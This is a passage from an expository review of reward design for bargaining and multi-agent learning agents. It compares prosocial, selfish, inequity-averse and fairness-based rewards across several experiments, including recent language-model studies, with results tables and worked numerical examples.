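A designer can also reward efficiency without rewarding an agent for its partner's points. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) did this in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, where agents negotiated a contract with six possible clauses. Each clause was good or bad for each side, and a side's good clauses added up to 12 points and its bad ones to −12. The agents took turns proposing which clauses to include, for at most 30 offers, and accepted an offer by repeating it. An agent used a small network to choose how many clauses to change from the previous offer, and a fixed rule to pick the changes that helped it most.

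Sunder and colleagues rewarded a "selfish" agent with its own points. A "prosocial" agent received its own points only if the contract was Pareto-optimal and gave both sides a positive score. It received −0.5 for any other contract. Both types received −0.5 for failing to agree.

This differs from a joint-surplus reward. In the pool of books and hats, six of the 32 divisions would qualify, including 7–6 and 9–2. The prosocial agent A would still prefer 9–2 to 7–6, although the total is 2 points lower. The agent would also have no reason to choose the 5–4 deal over a breakdown, because both earn −0.5. The trainer has to know both sides' values to check whether a deal qualifies. This is easy in a simulator with 64 possible contracts but hard in a real negotiation.

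The table shows how the agents did in 30,000 test games per pairing. The word in brackets is the type of partner an agent trained with. Scores are points divided by 12, and they seem to count failed negotiations as zero. The highest possible total averages 1.40.

| First agent | Second agent | Agreement | Offers | Qualifying deals | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained together* | | | | | |
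| Prosocial (prosocial) | Prosocial (prosocial) | 96% | 17.0 | 82% | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Selfish (selfish) | Selfish (selfish) | 88% | 17.5 | 75% | 0.54, 0.69 |
| Prosocial (selfish) | Selfish (prosocial) | 92% | 13.9 | 87% | 0.55, 0.73 |
| *Trained separately* | | | | | |
| Selfish (prosocial) | Selfish (selfish) | 59% | 26.5 | 56% | 0.42, 0.48 |
| Prosocial (prosocial) | Prosocial (selfish) | 98% | 9.9 | 63% | 0.51, 0.68 |
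| Prosocial (prosocial) | Selfish (selfish) | 90% | 24.0 | 70% | 0.44, 0.75 |
| Prosocial (prosocial) | Selfish (prosocial) | 90% | 24.6 | 64% | 0.45, 0.71 |
| Prosocial (selfish) | Selfish (selfish) | 93% | 11.9 | 69% | 0.50, 0.70 |

Among pairs that trained together, the prosocial pair had the highest total score, at 1.31, and the selfish pair was close behind at 1.23. One agent in the selfish pair had learned to give way, and it scored 0.54 while its partner scored 0.69.

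The 59% agreement rate is the clearest sign of what happens without such an arrangement. The two selfish agents had trained with different partners, and their total of 0.90 was lower than the 1.00 achieved by a crude hand-written procedure, in which each side names its ideal contract and they adopt the clauses that appear in both. But the test was severe, because neither agent was used to giving way. When a training run produced two selfish agents, Sunder and colleagues took the one that had outscored its partner and matched it with an agent that had trained with a prosocial partner.

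Prosocial agents from different training runs almost always reached agreement with each other, and did so quickly, but only 63% of their games ended in a qualifying deal, compared with 82% for the pair that trained together. So their readiness to agree carried over to a new partner better than their skill at finding efficient contracts.

Prosocial pairs also made mistakes that a selfish partner would have prevented. In one game, the best contract had two clauses and was worth 11 points to one side and 6 to the other. Two prosocial agents added a third clause that lowered each side's score by a point. A prosocial and a selfish agent in the same game left it out. According to Sunder and colleagues, prosocial agents sometimes offer clauses that are bad for themselves, while a selfish agent refuses clauses that hurt it. This is why the mixed pair that trained together had the highest rate of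 qualifying deals, 87%.

When a prosocial agent met a selfish one from another training run, the selfish agent took most of the surplus. In one pairing, the selfish agent scored 0.75 and the prosocial agent 0.44. But the prosocial agent would not have gained by being selfish, since the other selfish agent scored only 0.42 against the same opponent. A prosocial agent that had trained with a selfish partner scored 0.50 against that opponent.

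Sunder and colleagues also trained a fifth agent, which chose at each turn which of the other four would write its offer. It had a true joint-surplus reward, equal to the sum of both sides' points. It learned to start with a selfish agent's offers and switch to the prosocial agents' offers later. An agent rewarded for joint surplus can therefore open with a high demand, as long as it lowers that demand in time.

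### The contract agents against people

Sunder et al. then had 38 colleagues play three games against each of the five agents. They told the players to maximise their own score, but rewarded them for each game in which they outscored the agent. This was close to a win reward, so the players had little reason to accept a contract that left them behind the agent.

The paper reports that the selfish agents beat people in 61% and 68% of games, but these percentages count only games that ended in a deal. For the prosocial agent that trained with another prosocial agent, the published win, loss and draw rates fit 33, 46 and 11 out of 90 deals, and the agreement rate of 87.38% fits 90 deals in 103 games. The figures for the other four agents also fit whole numbers. The figures imply between 94 and 103 games per agent, fewer than the 114 that 38 people would play at three games each.

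| Agent | Deals / games | Agent's score | Person's score | Agent ahead, % of deals | Agent ahead, % of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial (prosocial) | 90 / 103 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 37% | 32% |
| Prosocial (selfish) | 92 / 99 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 40% | 37% |
| Selfish (selfish) | 76 / 103 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 61% | 45% |
| Selfish (prosocial) | 73 / 101 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 68% | 50% |
| Mixed | 83 / 94 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 47% | 41% |

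Neither selfish agent finished ahead in more than half of all its games. More than a quarter of their games ended without a deal, compared with 13% and 7% for the prosocial agents.

The average scores matter more than the wins. All five agents earned between 0.57 and 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 100 games each. The selfish agents got better terms but lost that advantage when negotiations broke down, as the 2017 own-share agent did with people. In this test, selfishness gained the agents' owners almost nothing but left the human opponents much worse off. They scored 0.39 and 0.44, compared with 0.57 and 0.62 against the prosocial agents.

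### When one prosocial learner helps itself

A developer usually controls only one side of a negotiation. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked when giving a single agent a prosocial reward would increase that agent's own payoff.

In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Suppose each player gets a reward of 2 if both hunt, 1 for foraging whatever the other does, and −2 for hunting alone. Both players do best if both hunt, but a player who doubts that the other will hunt forages to be safe. If the other player hunts with probability p, the average reward for hunting is 2p − 2(1 − p), which is at least 1 only when p is 75% or more. Two cautious learners can therefore settle on foraging, because each sees the other forage and becomes more doubtful that the other will hunt.

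Now give one player a reward that averages both payoffs, which ranks outcomes just as λ = 1 does. If one player hunts alone, this reward is −0.5 for either choice of role. Hunting is then better when

2p − 0.5(1 − p) ≥ −0.5p + (1 − p)

which holds for any p of at least 37.5%. The prosocial player hunts despite much greater doubt, its partner sees this and becomes more willing to hunt, and both end up with 2 instead of 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any two-player game of this type, raising either player's prosocial weight widens the range of starting beliefs from which learning leads to joint hunting. A high enough weight on one player is sufficient by itself.

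Their experiments with learning agents mostly agreed. In the simple game, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two. Having one also helped in a game where plants were worth more to both players if neither picked them early. It helped little in a game where the stag chased the nearest player, because the agents rarely reached the stag together while exploring. With five players, the effect depended on the structure of the group. One prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network helped greatly, but in a game where the member who made the least effort determined everyone's result, even five prosocial agents failed to coordinate.

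Bargaining agents face a similar choice between disclosing their values and guarding them. Two agents that both disclose can find the best swaps, but one that discloses alone may end up worse off. But the theorem requires that a player facing a hunter does better by hunting too. In bargaining, an agent facing an open, generous partner often does better by taking advantage. In the contract game, a selfish agent scored up to 0.75 against the prosocial agent, while that agent's prosocial training partner had scored about 0.65 against it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that game, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited when cooperation is not in both sides' interest. The theorem could still apply to negotiations in which good swaps are worth more than anything an agent could gain by concealing its values.

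The partner also has to be learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise playing selfishly with a partner that never adapts. *MAPoRL* (2025), a paper on language models that work together on answers, reports a small experiment with both kinds of partner. A learner whose fixed partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time tended to avoid collaboration, while two learners that adapted to each other learned to collaborate. Many bargaining agents train against fixed partners, which can't learn to cooperate in response to the agent's behavior.

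### Shared rewards for language models

Language models are still rarely trained on joint surplus for actual bargaining. GPT-3.5 trained at λ = 1 found better deals with a copy of itself than with people, and newer models trained on summed rewards have been easy to exploit. Most recent projects reward a model's own share even when the game allows joint gains. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), for example, a seller negotiates contracts with 7 to 10 issues that the two sides weigh differently. Its reward is its own utility if a deal closes and a fixed penalty otherwise, with small deductions for malformed or needless turns.

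*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) applied a shared reward to moral and practical dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, only one of which was learning, argued for up to seven turns from opposing viewpoints, such as cutting costs and raising quality. Another language model decided whether they had agreed on a concrete plan and scored the final answer from 0 to 5 for how well it served everyone's capacity to act. If they had not agreed, the score was 0.

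During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Another model judged the trained model's resolutions better than the original model's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons with a clear winner. A version trained on the same kind of score without negotiation won only 40% to 42%, so practice in reaching agreement may have mattered. But Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test the parts of their method separately, and they acknowledge that faster agreement could mean premature compromise. The debaters had viewpoints but no private payoffs, so nobody can tell from the scores whether one side conceded too much.

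A bonus for agreement may address the wrong problem for bargaining agents. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested current models on 160 buying and selling tasks and found that they reach agreements easily but seldom good ones. The best, a Claude model, came within 5% of the maximum combined gain in 21.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. Some agreements are also worse than none. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models to protect the interests of the person they act for. In its calendar task, the trained model scheduled fewer meetings, a change that an agreement bonus would have discouraged. But the share of outcomes with the best possible value for that person rose from 16% to 38%, and the share worth nothing fell from 63% to 35%.

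Shared rewards are much more common for teams of language models that work on one task and have nothing to divide. Because every agent receives the same reward, the algorithm cannot determine whose messages earned it, and an agent that contributed nothing gets as much credit as one that did the work. This problem would also affect joint-surplus bargaining. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that an early shared-reward method for teams did not directly address free-riding.

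One remedy is to reward disclosure. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), team members hold different private briefings. The training method scores the information they share, the questions they ask and the private answers they give, and attaches those scores to the relevant parts of each message. Because a model may rarely ask useful questions early in training, the method also adds a few demonstrations. In bargaining, such a reward would make sense only if both sides pursued joint surplus, since an opponent pursuing only its own share could use the disclosures against the agent.

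The largest experiment with a fully shared reward suggests that such a reward doesn't necessarily create a general concern for others. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run small organisations, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, on tasks such as software development and financial research. All the agents shared one reward. They became more helpful within their teams, and the share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

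Zarov and colleagues also tested the model on games it wasn't trained on. In a stag hunt where at least six of eight players had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, the share choosing it fell from 98% to 56% over training. The agents' written reasoning didn't become more openly self-interested, but it focused more on the safety of the guaranteed payoff. In a game where players could contribute to a common fund, contributions peaked at 81% of what players had, later fell to 31%, and then recovered to about half. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

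Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents became more willing to hunt stag because their reward counted the other player's payoff in the stag hunt itself. The Avalon agents had shared a reward only in other tasks, and in the test each had its own tokens to protect. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model on individual rewards, so the Avalon agents' growing caution may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the shared reward.

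## Rewarding equal outcomes

A joint-surplus reward ignores how a deal divides the surplus, while an inequity-averse reward penalises an agent for getting either less or more than its counterpart. Hughes and colleagues turned Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion into a training reward for neural networks in 2018, and Chawla and colleagues tried it on bargaining agents in 2023.

### Envy and guilt in two apple games

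Hughes and colleagues tested whether agents penalized for inequality would look after a shared resource. Their two main games have no offers or deals, so the results are evidence about the penalties but not about bargaining. In both games, five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area never recovers once agents pick it bare. In either game, an agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

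Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both games. Guilt, the penalty for being ahead, largely solved Cleanup. In groups of five agents with this penalty, two regularly cleaned the river, and the group collected far more apples. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others. Envy, the penalty for being behind, did not help, because penalizing an agent that never cleans doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it.

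In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but envy helped a great deal, even when just one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined neighbours who picked too fast, and they learned to hold back. A simplified case with two agents shows why it would do this. With an envy weight of 5, an agent one point behind loses 5 points of reward at every step while the gap lasts. Issuing a fine takes 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from the other, so the envious agent is immediately better off than if it had left the gap in place. But the fine also lowers their combined score by 51 points, and Hughes and colleagues found that fines used up a huge amount of what the group had gained.

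Refusing a deal punishes the other bargainer, like a fine, but the punisher gives up much more for the same effect. A responder who refuses 30% of a pie gives up 0.3 to take 0.7 away from the proposer, a ratio of about 2 to 1, compared with 50 to 1 for the fine. An envious bargainer should therefore punish less readily than an envious harvester.

The penalties also had an advantage in these games that they lack in a single negotiation. Greedy picking earns reward immediately but does its damage much later, so a learning algorithm has trouble connecting the two. Inequality appears as soon as one agent starts to overpick, so the penalty gives an early signal of the damage. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. In Deal or No Deal, both sides receive their points together at the end, so a penalty can't provide an earlier signal.

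Some smaller two-player tests come closer to bargaining. In one, an agent that held all the apples could press a button to send its remaining ones to the other player, and guilty agents did this significantly more often than selfish ones. In another, an agent with half as many apples as the other player could destroy the other's remaining apples, and envious agents did so although they gained none. These choices roughly match those in the ultimatum game, where one player offers part of a sum and the other can deny them the rest by rejecting the offer.

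Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group had it.

### Two rewards and three training partners

Chawla and colleagues came closest to directly testing a fairness reward in bargaining. They trained six agents on Deal or No Deal, combining two rewards with three training partners. The selfish reward was the agent's own points. The fair reward subtracted 0.75 from that for every point by which the agent ended behind or ahead of its partner.

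All six agents started as copies of an imitator network like the one in the 2017 experiment. Each then trained against one of three frozen partners: the imitator, a selfish agent or a fair agent. The selfish and fair partners had already trained against the imitator. Each agent played nearly 16,000 games. A game that reached 20 messages without a deal ended with zero points for both sides, so training included failed negotiations.

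Each agent then negotiated with about 100 people, each of whom took part only once. They earned about $2 for their time and a chance at a $10 bonus that depended on their performance and effort. In the table, brackets show the partner each agent trained with.

| Agent | Breakdown rate | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint points | Agent's points per deal | Person's points per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
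| Fair (imitator) | 5% | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 6.32 | 6.03 |
| Fair (fair) | 6% | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.43 | 6.24 |
| Fair (selfish) | 5% | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 6.12 | 5.89 |
| Selfish (imitator) | 20% | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 6.96 | 5.86 |
| Selfish (fair) | 24% | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 6.88 | 6.07 |
| Selfish (selfish) | 10% | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 6.54 | 6.85 |

The fair agents rarely failed to reach a deal, whichever partner they had trained with. The selfish agents that had trained with the imitator or a fair agent ended a fifth to a quarter of their negotiations with people without a deal, compared with a tenth for the one that had trained with a selfish agent.

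The two rewards explain this difference. When a fair agent is ahead, its reward equals a quarter of its own points plus three quarters of the other side's, so it has no reason to press for more, even if its partner never refuses. A selfish agent always gains from a larger share, so it can learn to stop asking for more only from failed negotiations. The imitator and the fair agent gave in too easily for it to learn this. The selfish partner held out until the game ended at 20 messages, and the agent learned to give way after receiving a reward of zero.

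One conversation illustrates how the other selfish agents had failed to learn to compromise. The agent, which had trained with a fair partner, valued the book at 8 points, the hat at 2 and the four balls at 0. The person offered it the book and asked for the rest, explaining that this would give them 5 points. The agent kept asking for both the book and the hat until the person left, so it missed a deal worth 8 points by holding out for 10.

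The fair agents had the opposite problem. In one game, a person asked for the hat and two of the three books, leaving the agent one book and both balls. The agent agreed at once and scored 4 points to the person's 8. The books were worth nothing to the person and 2 points each to the agent, so the agent could have kept all three and scored 8 without lowering the person's score. That 8–8 deal would have earned the agent a fair reward of 8, compared with 1 for the deal it took, but the agent had not learned to look for the better deal. Conversations with fair agents averaged under five messages, compared with between six and nine for the selfish agents.

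### Whose points changed

The agents' own average points did not differ significantly across the six designs. Selfish agents earned more per completed deal than fair agents (6.79 points against 6.28), but breakdowns cancelled this advantage. The selfish agent that trained with the imitator earned 6.96 points per deal, but 20% of its negotiations ended without one. It would have matched the fair agents' overall average of about 5.9 points if that share had been below 15%.

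The people's points did differ, averaging 5.73 with fair agents and 5.16 with selfish ones. The two sides' combined points were 11.67 and 10.72, respectively. As in the contract experiment by Sunder and colleagues, selfish agents gained their owners nothing measurable and left the other side worse off. The exception was the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner. People who negotiated with it got 6.18 points, the most of any group and slightly more than the agent got.

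People who negotiated with a fair agent were also significantly more satisfied with the outcome and liked the agent more. Chawla and colleagues attribute the satisfaction to the extra points, but that can't be the whole reason, because the selfish agent that gave people the most points was rated close to the fair agents and no higher. The conversations may also have mattered, since selfish agents took longer and repeated their demands, which people may dislike even when they get a good deal.

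Chawla and colleagues also had the six agents play one another, with 388 games per pairing. The two selfish agents that had trained with agreeable partners took advantage of the fair agents. When these two selfish agents played each other or copies of themselves, they kept repeating demands until the 20-message limit, and both sides scored very little. The selfish agent that had trained with a selfish partner scored well against all six, and its partners scored highly too. A fair reward therefore protected people from breakdowns but let greedy opponents exploit the fair agent, although in theory its envy penalty should have made it refuse the most lopsided deals.

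### Is self-interest with some failures enough?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the best of the six is the selfish agent that faced refusals in training. They compare this result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which people who pursue their own gain end up benefiting others. If they are right, a designer could leave fairness out of the reward and choose a tougher training partner instead.

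The experiment supports part of this. Among selfish agents, the tougher partner roughly halved the breakdown rate and raised the joint score by about 2 points, more than chance would easily explain. But the selfish agents' joint score with that partner, 12.09, was only 0.18 above the best fair agent's 11.91. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.64 in that difference, so the best fair agent could just as well be ahead.

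The study also tested only one trained agent per design, so the standard errors measure variation between people, not between training runs. Small networks can learn quite different behavior from one run to the next, so the agent with the selfish partner may have done well by chance.

The scoring makes the agents look more reliable than they were. In nearly 30% of the games, the agent and the person entered different divisions, which under the original rules would have scored zero for both sides. Chawla and colleagues read the conversations and corrected the entries, or discarded the game if the agreed deal was unclear. This is reasonable for studying bargaining, but it leaves most of these errors out of the breakdown rates. That may partly explain why this selfish agent failed in 20% of its games with people, while the own-share agent of 2017, which had the same reward and the same kind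 of partner, failed in 33%.

Because the envy and guilt weights were both set at 0.75, the experiment can't separate the effects of envy from those of guilt. An ideal proposer starts to offer an even split when its guilt weight reaches one half, so a weight of 0.75 was bound to produce a very accommodating agent. An agent with the same envy weight and no guilt would still turn down bad offers but would keep asking for as much as it could get. The experiment didn't train such an agent, which might have been a better rival to the selfish one.

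An agent exposed to failure may also learn the wrong lesson. An own-share agent whose partner never gives way does best by accepting whatever the partner leaves, because the only alternative is zero. A useful partner refuses bad offers and accepts good ones. The selfish agent seems to have learned, in part, to give in, since it earned less per deal than either the other two selfish agents or the people it faced. It did find good trades in some games. In one, the person valued only the book, and the agent gave up its claim to the book in exchange for the ball and two of the three hats, scoring 7 points to the person's 10. But in another, the person offered all the hats, worth 8 points to the agent, and the agent insisted on a ball too. The ball was worth 1 point to the agent and 3 to the person, so the joint score fell from 18 to 16, a loss that an own-share reward does nothing to discourage.

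These were single encounters. In repeated dealings, owners of the other selfish agents could lose future business because people rated those agents lower, which would favour the fair reward. Chawla and colleagues similarly say that people's ratings matter more in long-term relationships.

### A newer test of the training partner

Experiments with language models now provide better evidence on the partner half of the argument. Wang and colleagues trained 9-billion-parameter models on Deal or No Deal. They rewarded every agent for its own points and changed only its training partner. They then tested each agent with larger models, including GLM-5.2, which no agent had trained with. The table gives the agent's points out of 10, counting failures as zero.

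| Training partner | Agreement with that partner | Agreement with GLM-5.2 | Agent's points with GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the same model before training | 90% | 79% | 2.9 |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model | 86% | 88% | 5.2 |
| A second model that was also learning (two agents) | 97% | 95%, 93% | 5.6, 6.3 |

Own-share agents with a learning partner failed to reach a deal in only 5% to 7% of negotiations, about as often as Chawla and colleagues' fair agents did with people. They also earned more than the agents with frozen partners. So a low breakdown rate doesn't require a fairness penalty, though it does seem to require a carefully chosen partner, since the agent that practised with an untrained copy of itself did poorly in every respect once the partner changed.

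The comparison with Chawla and colleagues is loose. A person might resent a greedy offer, but GLM-5.2 is a language model. A malformed message also counted as a failure after two retries, so some of the improvement may come from following the format better. Wang and colleagues did not train an agent on a fair reward, and their agents rewarded for their own share reached agreement with copies of themselves only about 71% of the time.

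Chawla and colleagues had suggested training against many kinds of partner, but found that training became unstable when the partner was not fixed. Wang and colleagues kept it stable by sometimes bringing back older versions of the partner and by updating the two models at different rates. On a second task, selling cars by telephone, removing both measures made the seller's training collapse after about 25 iterations. Variety alone was no substitute there. A seller that trained against three different frozen models succeeded with 64% of test customers, compared with 85% for one that trained against a single frozen model and 90% for one whose partner was learning. (Success meant that the customer agreed to a follow-up contact in at least one of three calls.)

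### Rewards that favour equality without waste

An agent trained with the inequity-averse reward can reduce inequality by making the other side poorer, and no choice of training partner can fix this. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the resulting loss in a task where four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time. With own-share rewards, the resource was in use 96% of the time, but the most successful agent had it for 88% of the time and the least successful never had it. The inequity-averse reward, at Hughes and colleagues' best setting, made the split more even, cutting the most successful agent's share to 35%, but it also reduced use by a quarter, to 72%.

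Jiang and Lu proposed a "fair-efficient" reward instead:

reward = (average payoff / highest possible payoff) / (0.1 + the agent's relative distance from the average)

The reward is a fraction whose numerator grows with the total and whose denominator grows with inequality. Agents with this reward used the resource 90% of the time, and none had it for more than 28%. But they also had a controller that switched between a policy for gathering payoffs and others for staying out of the way. A single network with the same reward used the resource only 57% of the time, so the reward is apparently hard to learn from directly.

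*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (February 2026) replaces the usual sum of payoffs with proportional fairness. In its standard form, proportional fairness means maximising the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs. For two players, this ranks deals the same way as multiplying the two payoffs.

Both rewards can be calculated for the sample pool, although neither was designed for Deal or No Deal. The inequity-averse columns use Chawla and colleagues' weights.

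| Deal (A–B) | Sum | Inequity-averse, A | Inequity-averse, B | Fair-efficient, both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–6 | 13 | 6.25 | 5.25 | 3.67 | 42 |
| 8–4 | 12 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 32 |
| 9–2 | 11 | 3.75 | −3.25 | 0.75 | 18 |
| 5–4 | 9 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 2.13 | 20 |

All three designs rank 7–6 first, but they differ over 5–4 and 8–4. Moving from 5–4 to 8–4 gives A 3 more points and leaves B's points unchanged, yet B's inequity-averse reward falls from 3.25 to 1. The fair-efficient reward also falls, for both players, because two players are always equally far from their average. The product rises, as it does whenever one side gains and the other's payoff is positive and unchanged. It still ranks 5–4 slightly above 9–2, so it accepts a smaller total for a more equal split, but it never favours lowering one side's payoff when the other side gains nothing. Its weakness is that a deal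 giving one side zero, such as 10–0, scores no better than a breakdown.

Adding concern for the other side's payoff is another way to discourage waste. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used

reward = (0.3 × own^ρ + 0.7 × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where own and other's are the two agents' future payoffs. At ρ = 1 this is a plain weighted sum. Lower values of ρ give more influence to whichever payoff is smaller. They set ρ to 0.2 and trained pairs of small networks on a hard version of Cleanup.

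| Reward in Cleanup | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Combined payoff per step | Equality (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Average of both payoffs | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity-averse | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Altruism and fairness together | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The shared average produced the least equal result. One agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples, and a reward based on the total gave neither a reason to change. The inequity-averse agents had more equal results, but mainly because the one that didn't clean left some apples for the other. In Harvest, where payoffs were nearly equal under every reward, fairness made little difference and most of the effect came from altruism. Wei and colleagues tuned their own reward's two settings to each game, which may have widened its lead.

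### Unequal starting positions and outside judges

All these formulas treat equal payoffs as the goal, which is questionable when the two sides have unequal opportunities. Suppose the only deal on offer gives A 6 points and B 2. Under Chawla and colleagues' fair reward, B's reward is 2 − 0.75 × 4 = −1 for accepting and 0 for refusing, so B refuses and loses the 2 points it could have had, even though it was already the worse-placed side. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies this problem in games between unequal agents and uses Hughes and colleagues' penalty on running totals as one of its baselines.

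One response is to let a judge decide what is fair. In the simulated market of *FairMarket-RL* (2025), sellers earn a profit on each unit minus penalties for unsold goods and unmet demand. After every episode, a language model gives two scores between 0 and 1, one for how fairly the sellers treated buyers and one for how evenly the sellers fared. Training adds these scores to the agents' rewards with weights that rise from 0 to 1, so the agents can learn to trade before fairness counts for much. This might also help a bargaining agent that cannot yet close deals. A judge can allow for circumstances that a formula would miss, but the agents may learn to get high scores without treating each other fairly.

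Measuring success requires the same care. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) measures fairness using only the agents' individual rewards, and notes that an earlier study had also counted gifts between agents. A bargaining agent's high training reward could likewise simply reflect a bonus for fairness.

### Equal splits and fair reference points in language models

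Language models often split things evenly without any fairness reward. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiated over shared resources for projects with different needs. In 12.5% of rounds, both asked for the same quantity of a resource, and nearly half of those rounds had a worse joint result than was possible. The models seem to use the even split as a shortcut to avoid asking what the other side needs. An equal count of objects is easy to propose and sounds fair, but in the sample pool it gives 5–4 when 7–6 is possible.

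*From Chats to Markets* counted agreements that came close to the maximum combined gain and divided it reasonably evenly. The standard for evenness was lenient, and a split of 72% to 28% would pass. Claude and GPT-5.4 each reached such agreements in only 8% to 9% of tasks. Claude's lead in combined gain almost disappeared by this measure because its deals were often lopsided.

A fairness reward might therefore seem a natural next step for language models, but *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* uses fairness in a different way. For each Deal or No Deal scenario, its researchers list the Pareto-optimal divisions that are also envy-free, meaning that each side values its own objects at least as highly as the other side's. The agent's best score among these divisions, as a fraction of 10, becomes a reference point m. If z is the fraction the agent actually gets, then

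reward = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The reward is 0 for nothing and 1 for everything, and it rises fastest around the fair reference point. The purpose is to make scores comparable between easy and difficult scenarios. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way improved its average score from 0.58 to 0.66, about level with GPT-5.5.

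The formula uses a fair deal as its reference point, but it doesn't reward fairness. In the sample pool, A's reference point is 0.7, from the 7–6 division. A gets a reward of 0.60 for 7 points and 0.89 for 9, whatever B receives. The curve also makes risking a breakdown more attractive. A should give up a certain 7 points to hold out for 9 if the chance of success is above 67%, compared with 78% under a plain own-share reward.

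## When two agents are trained on different ideas of a fair deal

In the sample pool of books and hats, the joint surplus, the inequity-averse reward and the product of the payoffs are all highest for the 7–6 deal, so agents trained on different versions of fairness could agree on it. In other negotiations, each measure may be highest for a different deal. Suppose two players must choose among three deals, worth 12–4, 9–6 and 7–7, and get zero if they fail to agree.

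| Deal | Sum | Product | Smaller payoff | Same deal, player 2's points tripled | Sum | Product | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–4 | 16 | 48 | 4 | 12–12 | 24 | 144 | 12 |
| 9–6 | 15 | 54 | 6 | 9–18 | 27 | 162 | 9 |
| 7–7 | 14 | 49 | 7 | 7–21 | 28 | 147 | 7 |

The sum is highest for 12–4. The Nash product, which multiplies the two players' gains over no deal, is highest for 9–6. An equality standard, which makes the worse-off player's payoff as large as possible, picks 7–7. (A standard that looked only at the gap would rate no deal as highly as 7–7.)

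Measuring player 2's payoffs in a unit one third the size triples the numbers without changing the deals. Maximizing the sum now selects the third deal, and equalizing payoffs selects the first. Maximizing the product still selects the second, because every product triples.

### The missing common unit

If both payoffs are in dollars, there is no reason to triple one of them. Goods without a price may have no common unit. Roth and Malouf, in *Shared information in bargaining*, note that a person's choices determine a utility function only up to an interval scale. Its zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale.

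Deal or No Deal avoids the problem by making the whole pool worth 10 points to each player. If the pool were worth 30 to player B, every object in the sample pool would be worth more to B than to A, and a joint-surplus reward would be highest when B got everything.

A common fix is to rescale the payoffs. The "relative utilitarian" solution, which *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives from a set of axioms, divides each side's payoffs by the most that side could get and then adds them. In the example it picks 9–6, whichever unit player 2 uses. But the result depends on deals that nobody would choose. Adding a fourth deal worth 2–14 doubles player 2's maximum, and the rescaled sum switches to 12–4, while the deal with the highest Nash product stays the same. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues against rescaling and suggests the Nash product as a natural point for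 strangers to converge on.

Two agents that both use the product can still disagree about which deal is fair, because the product is calculated from each player's gain over no deal, and the agents may assume different payoffs for walking away. If player 1 could get 6 points elsewhere, its gains from the three deals would be 6, 3 and 1, and the product would be highest for 12–4.

People also disagree about which unit to split equally. In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, Roth and Schoumaker (1982) had pairs of students divide lottery tickets that could win one student $40 and the other $10. An even split gave them equal chances of winning. Giving 20% of the tickets to the student with the $40 prize and 80% to the other gave each an expected $8. Agreements in earlier experiments had clustered around these two divisions.

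Each of the 30 students played 25 games. In the first 15, two groups of ten unknowingly played against a computer, which pushed one group towards equal tickets and the other towards equal money. A third group played among themselves throughout. In the last ten games, every student played others from the same group and could see how those opponents had bargained before. When they agreed, the $40 players got 50% of the tickets in the equal-tickets group, 27% in the equal-money group and 43% in the third group. The differences did not fade over the ten games. Nine of 50 negotiations failed in each of the two trained groups, compared with 15 of 50 in the third, although this difference could be due to chance.

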